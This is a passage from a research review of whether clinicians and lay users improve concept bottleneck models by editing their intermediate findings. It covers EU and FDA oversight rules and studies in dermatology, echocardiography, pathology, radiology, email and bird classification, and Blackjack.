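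Gao and colleagues' main addition to earlier work is that a person's error depends on what the system shows her. A highly confident prediction may pull a physician towards the AI's answer, while a warning may lead her to look more carefully. Their method therefore chooses what to display as well as whom to ask. By the same reasoning, a list of filled-in findings may influence the clinician who is supposed to check it.

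### Reading before seeing the AI

One way to prevent that influence is to hide the model's output at first. The radiologist looks at the ultrasound, records the margin and the other findings, and commits to a diagnosis. The software reveals the model's version only afterwards, so a wrong prediction cannot shape her first judgement. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and others in support of holding the prediction back. In that experiment, telling people that an AI system had passed a task to them, without showing them its prediction, could improve their performance.

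An independent reading protects only the first judgement. Once the radiologist sees that the model disagrees, she may still replace a correct finding with a wrong one. She also has to assess every finding in every case, so she loses the time a filled-in list would have saved.

This alternative is the easiest for supporters to adopt, because it can keep the editable list. The software could hide the model's findings until the radiologist has entered her own, then show only those that differ from hers. She would settle each difference and the model would recompute the diagnosis. If the model got a margin wrong and her first reading was right, the software would show her the difference. This would meet two of the conditions in the table, that she looks at the finding and that she notices the error. It would not catch errors that she and the model share.

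### What regulators require

Neither European nor American regulators have made editable findings a condition for using diagnostic AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. An ordinary classifier could meet the last of these requirements without showing the radiologist any intermediate findings, as long as she can reject its diagnosis.

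The requirement does not yet apply to medical device manufacturers. In July 2026, lawmakers amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules on AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From then on, manufacturers' duties will include human oversight, in addition to those under existing device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Hospitals that use high-risk devices will probably have to inform their staff about the oversight requirements, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

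The EU could still reduce these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from most of the Act through a separate revision of device law, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept these devices within it but lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

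In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One excludes any software that analyses a medical image. Another requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA links this requirement to automation bias, and it does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets it, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a proper review.

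One of the FDA's examples draws a line almost exactly between the two parts of a concept bottleneck model. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that uses a radiologist's own findings to draft a report, with a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for her to review and revise. If the same software also generates the findings from the image, the rules apply. A model that generates findings from an ultrasound is therefore a device, however easily a radiologist can review or edit them. The guidance is non-binding and mainly addresses which products count as devices, so it gives developers little reason to add an editing function.

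The FDA has also begun to consider how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, and it released a discussion paper in August 2026. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA judges risk in the paper by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The discussion paper is not draft guidance, and formal policy may be months or years away.

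According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also suggests that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients' limited expertise makes errors harder to recognise. That reasoning relies on clinicians to notice errors, as does the case for editable findings. But a radiologist could be far better than her patient at spotting wrong margins and still miss many.

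## What clinicians did when they could edit findings

Few researchers have let clinicians correct a model's findings themselves. In Yang and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, every correction came from the dataset's labels, although they call it "clinician intervention". Ma and Gilhuijs defer testing with radiologists to future work. The most direct evidence on doctors editing a concept bottleneck model's findings comes from a small dermatology experiment. Cardiologists and pathologists have also corrected the intermediate output of other AI tools, in one case on thousands of scans.

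### Twelve doctors and ten skin images

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, recruited 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, from trainees to consultants. Each doctor looked at the same ten photographs and had to tell melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble it. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion. It listed 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Moving a slider immediately recomputed the diagnosis. Half the doctors also saw heat maps marking the parts of the photograph that had influenced each finding. (The same paper reports a larger experiment in which lay people played Blackjack with a similar model.)

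The model was right on 88% of its test images but on only seven of the ten images in the experiment. Both versions of the software allowed editing, and every group of doctors used AI, so the results cannot show whether the model helped them.

Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 edits between them, and two of those doctors made almost 60. The paper's averages imply that the doctors edited findings in about 32 of the 120 readings (12 doctors with ten images each). In testing, 91% of the model's findings were correct, so a list of 22 findings would typically contain about two errors. If the ten images were typical, the doctors left many wrong findings uncorrected.

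Some of the edits were probably not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the doctor moved the slider only once and left it within 0.1 of either end, and 48 of the 93 edits met that definition. The other 45 were partial or repeated moves, which suggested that the doctor was unsure or testing how the model would respond. Doctors with heat maps made only 11 edits, all exploratory, and apparently returned every finding they touched to near its starting value. Doctors without heat maps made the other 82, but one or two very active people could account for that difference.

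The clinicians' edits generally improved the findings' accuracy against the dataset's labels or left it about the same. But only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, and after one to three edits the model was right about as often as before. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relied on different findings from the ones doctors use.

The doctors' own diagnoses were almost equally accurate whether or not they edited the findings. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

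| | Doctors who edited | Doctors who never edited |
|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 7 | 5 |
| Correct on all images | 55 of 70 (78.6%) | 39 of 50 (78.0%) |
| Correct on melanoma | 31 of 35 (88.6%) | 22 of 25 (88.0%) |
| Correct on seborrhoeic keratosis | 24 of 35 (68.6%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) |

The p-value for the overall difference was 0.46, meaning that if editing had no effect, the editors would still lead by this much almost half the time by chance. The doctors who never edited would have been ahead with one more correct answer.

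This is weak evidence that editing does nothing. The published margins of error are compatible with editors being from about 11 percentage points less accurate to 12 points more accurate. The doctors also chose whether to edit, so if the less confident ones were more likely to use the sliders, a real benefit could have been hidden. And the model misdiagnosed only three images, so there were few chances for an edit to correct a diagnosis. A larger trial would need more doctors, more images, and random assignment of who could edit.

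### Did the doctors trust the model too much?

When doctors left the findings alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they edited the findings, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who didn't edit trusted the model too much, and that editing helped the others judge it better.

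The paper describes its comparison of edited and unedited readings as one between two groups of people, but the margins of error fit 88 unedited readings and 32 edited ones. A doctor who edited only some images would therefore count in both groups. Doctors may also have edited because they disagreed with the model. One who thinks it has mistaken a keratosis for melanoma has more reason to open the sliders than one who agrees with it. The p-value of 0.03 came from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A test in both directions would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

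High agreement does not prove misplaced trust either. The published percentages imply that the doctors were right in about 90% of the readings where the model was right, and in only about half of those where it was wrong. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the three images the model got wrong were hard for everyone. Furby and colleagues could have told these explanations apart if some doctors had read the same images without AI.

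In the edited readings, the model's final diagnosis agreed with the doctor's 65.6% of the time, the same rate as its original diagnosis. If the doctors had been correcting the findings to match what they saw, agreement should have risen. The rise to 78.1% that Furby and colleagues report counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave at any point in the reading. With only two possible diagnoses, a doctor must agree with one of them whenever an edit flips the answer.

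Furby and colleagues' 2025 preprint and the published version have the same main tables. Both versions state that doctors without heat maps reversed 17.6% of their edits, but the table lists six reversals and 82 edits, or 7%. The 17.6% figure seems to be based on only the 34 exploratory edits.

The doctors had no patient history and only one photograph of each lesion. In a clinic they would have had more information, which might make wrong findings easier to spot but might also make the model's output matter less.

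### Cardiologists correcting heart measurements

Heart ultrasound provides much larger studies. Doctors use it to measure the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Someone traces the inner wall of the chamber when it is full and again when it has contracted, and software calculates the two volumes:

ejection fraction = (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

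In an invented example, the tracings give volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres, so the ejection fraction is 50%. If a cardiologist sees that the second outline is too small and redraws it to enclose 80 millilitres, the ejection fraction falls to 33%. The tracing serves as an editable finding, and correcting it changes the result because a formula calculates the ejection fraction from the traced volumes.

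In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 3,495 existing scans from one hospital to an initial tracing by either AI or a sonographer, the technician who normally does this work. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the scans and adjusted the tracings where they saw fit, without knowing whether AI or a sonographer had made them.

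| | AI tracing | Sonographer's tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the ejection fraction at all | 63.2% of scans | 69.4% |
| Changed it by more than 5 percentage points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Change crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average gap between starting and final values | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Average gap between final value and an earlier cardiologist's | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |
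| Median review time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

Cardiologists edited far more often than the dermatologists, who changed findings in about 27% of their readings. This may be because a cardiologist has to report an ejection fraction and ordinarily changes it by adjusting the tracing, while the dermatologists could record a different diagnosis without using the sliders.

The cardiologists made fewer large changes to the AI's tracings than to the sonographers'. They probably weren't deferring more to the AI, because they mostly couldn't tell which tracings it had made. They guessed correctly for 32% of the scans, wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

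It is harder to say whether the corrections made the measurements more accurate. Cardiologists could edit the tracings in both groups, so the trial compared two starting points rather than editing with no editing. The only outside check was an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same scan, which could also be wrong. In both groups, the final values stayed much closer to the starting tracing than to that earlier reading. He et al. attributed this to anchoring, the pull of the first value a person sees. A cardiologist may therefore correct a tracing in the right direction but stop short of the value she would have reached on her own.

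Some corrections could have affected treatment. Doctors consider an implanted defibrillator when a patient's ejection fraction is 35% or lower. In 22 of the 1,740 scans that began with an AI tracing, or about one in 80, the cardiologist's final value was on the other side of that threshold from the AI's. The trial data don't show how many of those 22 changes were right.

In a later trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers*, Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues (2025) randomly chose the days on which four sonographers at a Tokyo hospital had help from AI in their normal work. The sonographers scanned 585 patients over 38 days. On AI days the software made most of the measurements, the sonographers redid any they thought were inaccurate, and specialist doctors finalised the reports.

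For nearly every type of measurement, the staff accepted more than 90% of the AI's values without a significant change. They accepted fewer for the width of the main pumping chamber, with 86.7% accepted when the chamber was full and 70.6% when it was contracted. So they did not simply approve everything, and they made most changes where the AI seems to have been weakest.

A high acceptance rate does not show that the accepted values were right. The reports contained an average of 85 measurements on AI days, compared with 25 on other days, and an examination took 13 minutes. A sonographer who spent the whole examination checking values would have had about nine seconds for each. The final values also started as the AI's values, which partly explains why the two agree so closely.

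Some corrections may only replace one reasonable reading with another. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review of AI echocardiography tools, describes a test on 602 scans in which AI measured 23 features of the heart. The AI's measurements were closer to those of each of three human readers than the readers' measurements were to one another. If that holds in practice, cardiologists who change a value may be following their own measuring habits as often as fixing a mistake.

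### Pathologists correcting the evidence for a grade

Pathologists have used a tool closer to a concept bottleneck model. In *xPath*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020) built software for grading meningioma, a common brain tumour, from images of tissue slides. AI looks for eight features that matter to the grade, and the software combines them using the World Health Organization's published rules. For example, 4 to 19 dividing cells in ten high-magnification fields make a tumour grade II, and 20 or more make it grade III. The pathologist can approve or reject each cell the AI has marked, or override a whole feature, and the software updates the grade.

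The diagnosis step applies rules that pathologists already know, so they can predict how a correction will affect the diagnosis and tell when one is worth making. With seven dividing cells on the list, a tumour is safely inside grade II, and one mistake hardly matters. With 19, a single missed cell would change the grade, so pathologists kept looking. One found five more and moved the tumour to grade III.

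Gu and colleagues tested xPath with 12 pathology professionals, most of them senior trainees. The participants graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath, and 7 of 12 with an ordinary slide viewer that had no AI. The difference could be due to chance, since a standard test for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.12. The comparison also covers the whole tool, so participants may have done better because the AI found the suspicious areas for them, whether or not they corrected anything.

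All three mistakes with xPath were grades that were too low, and Gu and colleagues attribute each to over-reliance on the AI. The participants had carefully checked the evidence on the screen but missed features that the AI had failed to detect. One said they "got caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgot to examine the whole case. Participants could decline a false detection with one click, but a missed cell had no box to click on. A concept bottleneck model partly addresses this problem because it also lists absent findings, so a missed jagged margin would appear as a low value that a radiologist could question.

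The participants checked the AI's evidence in addition to their usual examination, so each case took an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds, 1 minute 17 seconds longer than with the ordinary viewer. Even so, they said xPath took less effort, and all 12 preferred it.

A small part of another study comes closest to a direct test of a clinician's corrections. *Breast cancer survival prediction using an automated mitosis detection pipeline* describes software that finds dividing cells in breast tumours, chooses an area of the slide and counts the cells there. In 30 cases, an experienced pathologist reclassified the objects the software had found, ran the area selector again and checked the objects in the newly selected area. Agreement with the scores in the original pathology reports was 0.21 before the corrections and 0.43 after them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

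In this case a real clinician corrected the findings, and the software's recomputed result was closer to the reference. But the reference was another human count, made under a microscope. Pathologists often differ on such counts, and one pathologist's corrections could bring the software closer to how pathologists usually count without making it more accurate. The uncorrected software had already predicted patients' survival about as well as the original counts did, so it is unclear how much the corrections could have helped. The pathologist also checked every object the software had found in the tumour, which is far more work than editing a few doubtful findings.

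Pathologists also seem to like having some control. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019), 12 pathologists used SMILY, which searches for images similar to the one under examination and lets the user refine the search. They worked on six prostate images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, and rated SMILY more useful for diagnosis, less effortful and more trustworthy than a conventional interface. These ratings are opinions of the tool, though, and refining a search changes which images the pathologist sees rather than a diagnosis made by the AI.

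### Adding a radiologist's opinion to the model's

Clinicians can also improve a model's answer without editing its findings. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) asked 11 radiologists to look at brain scans taken without contrast dye and predict whether any tumour would light up if the patient received the dye. Each radiologist read 100 cases, first alone and later with the model's prediction on the screen. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

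The researchers then combined these answers with the model's. They tuned how much weight to give the radiologist and whether to use her opinion only when the model was unsure. In an invented example, the model puts the chance that the tumour lights up at 0.55. The radiologist is fairly sure it won't, which the software records as 0.10, and her opinion has a weight of 0.3. The combined figure is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.42, so the answer changes from yes to no.

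The table shows the balanced accuracy of each arrangement.

| Who gave the final answer | Working alone | With the other's help |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.698 | 0.743 |
| Model | 0.824 | 0.841 |

Ruffle and colleagues describe the model supported by a radiologist as the best arrangement, but its lead over the model alone is small, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.774 to 0.874 and 0.791 to 0.891) mostly overlap. The radiologists' opinions mainly reduced false alarms. Specificity rose from 0.727 to 0.779, while sensitivity fell from 0.920 to 0.910.

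Radiologists who saw the model's prediction and then made the final decision themselves were less accurate than the model alone. When a formula instead combined their opinion with the model's prediction, giving their opinion limited weight, the combination did at least as well as the model. This supports the earlier argument that a less accurate clinician can still add something to a better model.

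In the study by Ruffle and colleagues, radiologists answered the same question as the model, and the researchers added the radiologists' answers afterwards. Nobody edited a step in the model's working, so the study is not evidence for correcting findings. The approach suggests a different way to handle a correction, although Ruffle and colleagues did not test it. If a radiologist calls a margin jagged and the model classifies it as smooth, the software could average the two values, weighted by how reliable each source usually is, instead of discarding the model's value.

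### Ultrasound products and effects on patients

Evidence about ultrasound products with editable descriptors tends to measure the overall effect of the software's assistance. Koios DS, for example, lets physicians edit its descriptors of thyroid nodules, and the clinical evidence Innolitics lists for it includes a study with multiple readers. Studies of this type usually compare physicians' performance with and without the software. To measure what editing adds, researchers would also need readers who could see the same descriptors but not change them.

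None of the studies in this section measured whether correcting findings changed what happened to patients. Ruffle and colleagues write of the "greatest patient benefit", but they mean more accurate predictions. He and colleagues say their trial was too small to assess long-term outcomes, and Sakamoto and colleagues measured examination times, fatigue and image quality. Another heart-ultrasound trial began in November 2025 and aims to include 1,200 participants. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists its goals as accuracy, reading time and consistency.

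## What larger experiments with lay users found

Every doctor in the dermatology experiment had the model's diagnosis, its findings and the sliders, so the experiment could not separate their effects. That would take at least four groups: one without AI, one that sees only the model's answer, one that also sees its findings, and one that can also edit them. Each group must be large enough to detect differences of a few percentage points, and that many specialists would be hard to recruit. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge emails, birds and playing cards. These tasks are not diagnoses, but only these experiments are large enough to estimate what editing adds to seeing the model's answer and findings.

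### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 people recruited online. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people used photographs to tell apart two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The researchers wanted the tasks to differ in how familiar they were and how subjective the findings were. Most people know emails better than these sparrows, but they can see whether a bird's chest is striped, while whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the findings independently, they agreed on 90% of them for the birds and 74% for the emails.

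Each person judged ten items and never learned which answers were right. The model had six yes/no findings, three pointing to each answer. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. The table shows how often people in each group were right.

| What people had | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and visible findings | 83% | 82% |
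| Its answer and editable findings | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from the model's answer alone, which added five or six points. Showing users its findings added two or three more, and letting them edit the findings added at most one. All three groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it in the email experiment, but only the two that saw findings did in the sparrow experiment. No difference between the groups with AI was statistically significant in either experiment.

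Given the published margins of error, editing could still have a small effect, either a benefit of up to about three points with emails and five with sparrows, or a harm of about five points in either task. Someone who copied the model would have scored 80%, and the best groups scored only about three points higher.

Part of the gain from visible findings may have come from teaching. Before they started, only the two groups with findings read a definition of each finding and learned which answer it pointed to. Someone who has just read that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow can use that fact without the model's help. A radiologist already knows what a jagged margin suggests, so she would gain less from such a lesson.

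Bogani and colleagues also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow experiment, nearly all for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI, 19 in the group that could see the findings but not edit them, and nine in the group that could edit them. The people left in the group without AI may have been unusually attentive, in which case the table understates how much the AI helped. The comparison between visible and editable findings is more reliable, because few people in either group failed.

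### What perfect corrections would have done

The two tasks also differed in how much correcting the findings could help. When the researchers replaced every finding with its reference value, the email model's accuracy on its test emails rose only from 92.3% to 93%, while the sparrow model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%. A simulated user who corrected every finding in the sparrow task and then accepted the model's answer would therefore have made no mistakes.

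That 100% is partly an artefact of the bird dataset, which assigns the same findings to every photograph of a species, and of the researchers' choice of six findings that differ between these two sparrows. The reference findings therefore identify the species. Even so, the sparrow task left far more room for improvement than the email task, and people who could edit the findings still scored only about one point more than people who could only view them.

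Being able to edit a model's findings is most useful when the model is wrong, but the results for those cases conflict. On the emails that the model misjudged, people who could see its findings were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. People who could also edit the findings did slightly worse than those who could only see them. On the misjudged sparrows, the published averages imply that people were right about 69% of the time without AI, 55% with the model's answer, 50% with visible findings and 60% with editable ones. Editing may have recovered some of the accuracy people lost by following a wrong model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

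### The people who never edited

About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow results, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. That is significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of the group that saw only the model's answer, though only just (p = 0.049), but not significantly higher than the 82% accuracy of the group with visible findings.

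The higher figure is subject to self-selection. The researchers randomly assigned who could edit, but participants chose whether to do it. Those who did may have been more careful people who would have scored well anyway. Leaving out those who didn't edit would then remove less careful people from the editing group but not from the other groups.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that self-selection probably can't explain the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors did not produce a comparable improvement with emails. Their own tables weaken this reply. They compare the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) with the odds for people without AI. Leaving out the non-editors raised this ratio from 1.98 to 2.69 with sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 with emails. The email rise is smaller, but self-selection could account for much of both rises.

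The non-editors' scores support the same conclusion. If all 86 people averaged 83% and the 56 who edited averaged 86%, the other 30 must have averaged about 77%, or between 75% and 80% allowing for rounding. These 30 saw the same information as the group with visible findings, which averaged 82%. The people who ignored the switches were probably also paying less attention to the birds, since having an unused switch is unlikely to make anyone worse at identifying them.

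The better evidence for editing compares answers instead of people. Participants were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed at least one finding and 79% of the others. The difference remained when the analysis included only people who edited at some point and allowed for some birds being harder than others, so careful people and easy birds cannot fully explain it. But a person who edits a finding has probably looked closely at that bird, and looking closely, rather than editing, may explain the higher accuracy. Emails showed no such difference (82% and 83%).

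### When edits repair more than they spoil

Participants changed 33% of the sparrow findings the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong findings and 9% of the right ones. They could tell wrong findings from right ones to some degree, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

Right findings usually outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken edits can do more damage than the good edits undo. Let w be the share of findings that are wrong, a the share of wrong findings that people change, and b the share of right findings that they change. If every edit flips a yes to a no or the reverse, then out of all findings:

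repaired = a × w

spoiled = b × (1 − w)

Edits improve the list when the first number is larger than the second, which happens when

w > b / (a + b)

For sparrows the threshold is 0.05 / 0.38, or about 13%. For emails it is 0.09 / 0.31, or about 29%. The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 findings.

| Share of findings that are wrong | Sparrows: repaired / spoiled | Emails: repaired / spoiled |
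|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 / 45 | 22 / 81 |
| 20% | 66 / 40 | 44 / 72 |
| 30% | 99 / 35 | 66 / 63 |

The email model got about 10% of its findings wrong on its test set, well below its threshold of 29%. The sparrow model got about 38% wrong, well above its threshold of 13%, though the 38% is probably too high for the photographs in the experiment. The dataset's labels count a striped chest as present even when the bird faces away from the camera, and the researchers used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts. By the researchers' own labels, the model got at most two of the six findings wrong for each bird it classified correctly.

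The calculation is a pessimistic bound, because many edits were probably experiments. The instructions invited people to click on a finding to see whether the answer would change, and a second click restored the original value, so an edit that someone undid caused no harm. If three percentage points of each rate came from such edits, then people lastingly changed 30% of the wrong sparrow findings and 2% of the right ones. The threshold would fall to about 6% for sparrows and, by the same reasoning, to 24% for emails. Leaving out the people who never edited would not change the threshold, because it would raise both rates in the same proportion.

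The more accurate a model is, the more selective its users have to be for their edits to help. If 5% of findings are wrong, users have to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong finding as a right one. The sparrow participants were between six and seven times as likely, and the email participants about two and a half times. About 9% of the dermatology model's findings were wrong, so the doctors needed to be about ten times as likely.

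Wrong findings may do harm even when the model's answer is right, because a user who spots one may stop believing the answer. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect among the sparrows the model had classified correctly. As the number of wrong findings rose, people who could only look at the findings became less likely to give the right answer, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the two trends was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant alone, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. If the effect is real, editing helps partly by letting people fix a visible mistake without rejecting the model's answer.

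Editing may also have made people more critical of the model. In both experiments, people who edited agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice, compared with people who saw only the answer. The two groups' overall trust ratings did not differ significantly. Some doubt was reasonable, since the model was wrong on one item in five.

### Blackjack with a good model and a worse one

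Furby and colleagues varied both the quality of the model and what people could do with it. They recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. At each turn a player could take another card, stop, or give up the hand for a smaller loss. The model took an image of the cards as input, listed findings such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. A published strategy guide determined which move was right, so luck with the cards did not affect the score.

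The better model recommended the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. To make a worse model, the researchers trained it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, then used it on ordinary cards, where it was right 81.3% of the time. Each person played one game without AI and 14 with one of the two models. The table shows accuracy for the eight groups of 13 people. The groups that could edit are split by whether people did.

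| What people had | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and visible findings | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable findings, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable findings, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable findings and heat maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Editable findings and heat maps, never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |

People who saw findings did better than people who saw only the recommended move. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-tailed test, but it would be about 0.08 in a two-tailed test.

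The effect of editing seems to have depended on the model. With the better one, both the editors and the non-editors scored below the 91.0% of people who could only look, so the groups that could edit must have averaged less too, however many people did so. With the worse model, editors did better than non-editors. Self-selection could again explain that, and with 13 people in a group the margins of error are several points wide. Across both models, Furby and colleagues found no significant benefit from editing. (Their overall averages put editors at 83.3% and non-editors at 84.7%, but every group of editors scored at least 83.4%, so the two labels are probably swapped.)

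The break-even calculation helps explain why editing might affect the two models differently. The better model got 99.8% of its findings right, so there was almost nothing to correct, and its recommendations became less accurate after people's edits. The worse model got 96.4% right, and its recommendations stayed as accurate or improved. As people gained experience, they edited correct findings less often but still changed about two findings per move when the model had misread something. A misread card is easy to recognise because people agree on what each card shows.

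Even so, editing was rare. Of the 52 people who could edit, 23 did, and they made 243 edits on only 60 moves in 728 games. Of those edits, 29 changed the recommended move. The model's recommendation matched the person's choice on 46 of the 60 moves before the edits and on 50 afterwards.

### Switches, sliders and heat maps

The two teams gave users different controls for making corrections. Furby and colleagues used sliders again, even for facts such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. In the Blackjack experiment, 160 of the 243 edits were partial or repeated moves. Bogani and colleagues argue that a halfway value means little for such facts and adds noise to the results, so they used boxes that users clicked to switch between blue (detected) and grey (undetected). Neither team compared switches with sliders on the same task.

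Switches have their own drawback, because they let a user contradict the model but not confirm an uncertain finding. Suppose a model gives an irregular margin a value of 0.45 and displays it as absent. A radiologist who agrees might want to set the value to 0, but the switch can only change it to 1. Separate buttons for "present" and "absent" would solve this problem. The display also hides the model's confidence, so two sparrows with identical boxes could receive different answers, and the instructions had to warn people about this.

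Long lists of findings may discourage people from checking them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) put the useful limit at 32 findings or fewer, based on studies with human participants. That limit applies to explanations that people read, and editing probably demands more attention. Bogani and colleagues showed only six findings to keep the task manageable, and about 35% of their participants never edited. Among the dermatology doctors, who had 22 sliders, 5 of 12 never edited, and neither did 29 of 52 Blackjack players. These figures would fit the idea that short lists and simple controls encourage editing, but the tasks also differed, and half the Blackjack players had a model with almost nothing to correct. A limit of six would work better for breast ultrasound, where a model may need only five descriptors, than for a task with many possible diseases.

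How findings are named also matters. Bogani and colleagues reworded some findings to make them easier to understand, and in two cases the new name described a different feature. The model had learned to detect a brown crown, but participants saw "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of feathers. A finding about the colour of the back of the neck became "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who correctly saw no tuft and switched off "crested head" was actually removing the brown crown from the model's findings, which made the model less likely to predict a Savannah sparrow. This may have hidden some of the benefit of editing. Disagreement between radiologists over what a term means could have the same effect.

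Heat maps seem to change how people edit. In Blackjack, 58 of 128 edits by people without heat maps looked like straightforward corrections, compared with 25 of 115 by people with them. Doctors with heat maps made no such corrections. Furby and colleagues suggest that the maps give people some of the insight they would otherwise seek by editing.

It is less clear that heat maps make anyone more accurate. In Blackjack, participants who saw heat maps scored higher with the worse model and slightly lower with the better model. Doctors with heat maps were right on 81.7% of the skin images, compared with 75.0% for doctors without them, but the difference was only four answers out of 60, and even a one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.09.

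### What may not carry over to clinicians

Clinicians will probably be more selective editors than the public. A radiologist has seen thousands of lesion margins, while participants in the sparrow experiment had studied three example photographs of each species. If, hypothetically, a radiologist changed 60% of wrong findings and 3% of right ones, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Clinicians' edits would then affect the findings more favorably than the lay results suggest.

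Training may also protect people from following a wrong answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI advice on skin conditions with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, persuasive written explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, and had the same effect, though much weaker, on people with clinical training. Orson Xu, who led the study, said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner", as quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. In both groups, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when it was wrong. The participants with AI in the email and sparrow experiments also saw the model's answer as they judged each item.

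Specialists' work differs from the lay tasks in other ways that make the lay results look too hopeful. Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable findings help most when users are unsure of the answer and the findings are easy to identify. Specialists often know their task well, and some of their findings, such as the features of a breast lesion, are matters of judgement. These conditions resemble those of the email experiment, where editing added nothing. But the two lay tasks differed in several ways, including how much a perfect correction could improve the model, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

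The researchers also deleted senders' addresses, which the model didn't use, from the emails because a suspicious address might have let people ignore the findings altogether. In a clinic, a patient's history or earlier scans may settle the diagnosis before anyone looks at the model's findings.

Finally, the participants saw more errors than a clinician might. The model was wrong on two of every ten items, and the two possible answers were equally common. In breast screening, most women have no cancer, and a hospital would hope for a more accurate model. A radiologist would then have to keep checking findings through long runs of cases that the model gets right, whereas the email and sparrow participants had to stay alert for only ten items.

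## Whether clinicians notice wrong findings

The participants in the sparrow experiment changed a third of the findings the model got wrong. Clinicians would probably do better, but researchers have mostly tested whether they notice a wrong diagnosis or measurement, rather than a wrong finding in a list. This gap matters because models often get findings wrong. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists reviewed the wrong diagnoses of AI models that read both images and text, and traced most of the errors to skin features the models had missed or misread, rather than to faulty reasoning afterwards.

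### What counts as automation bias

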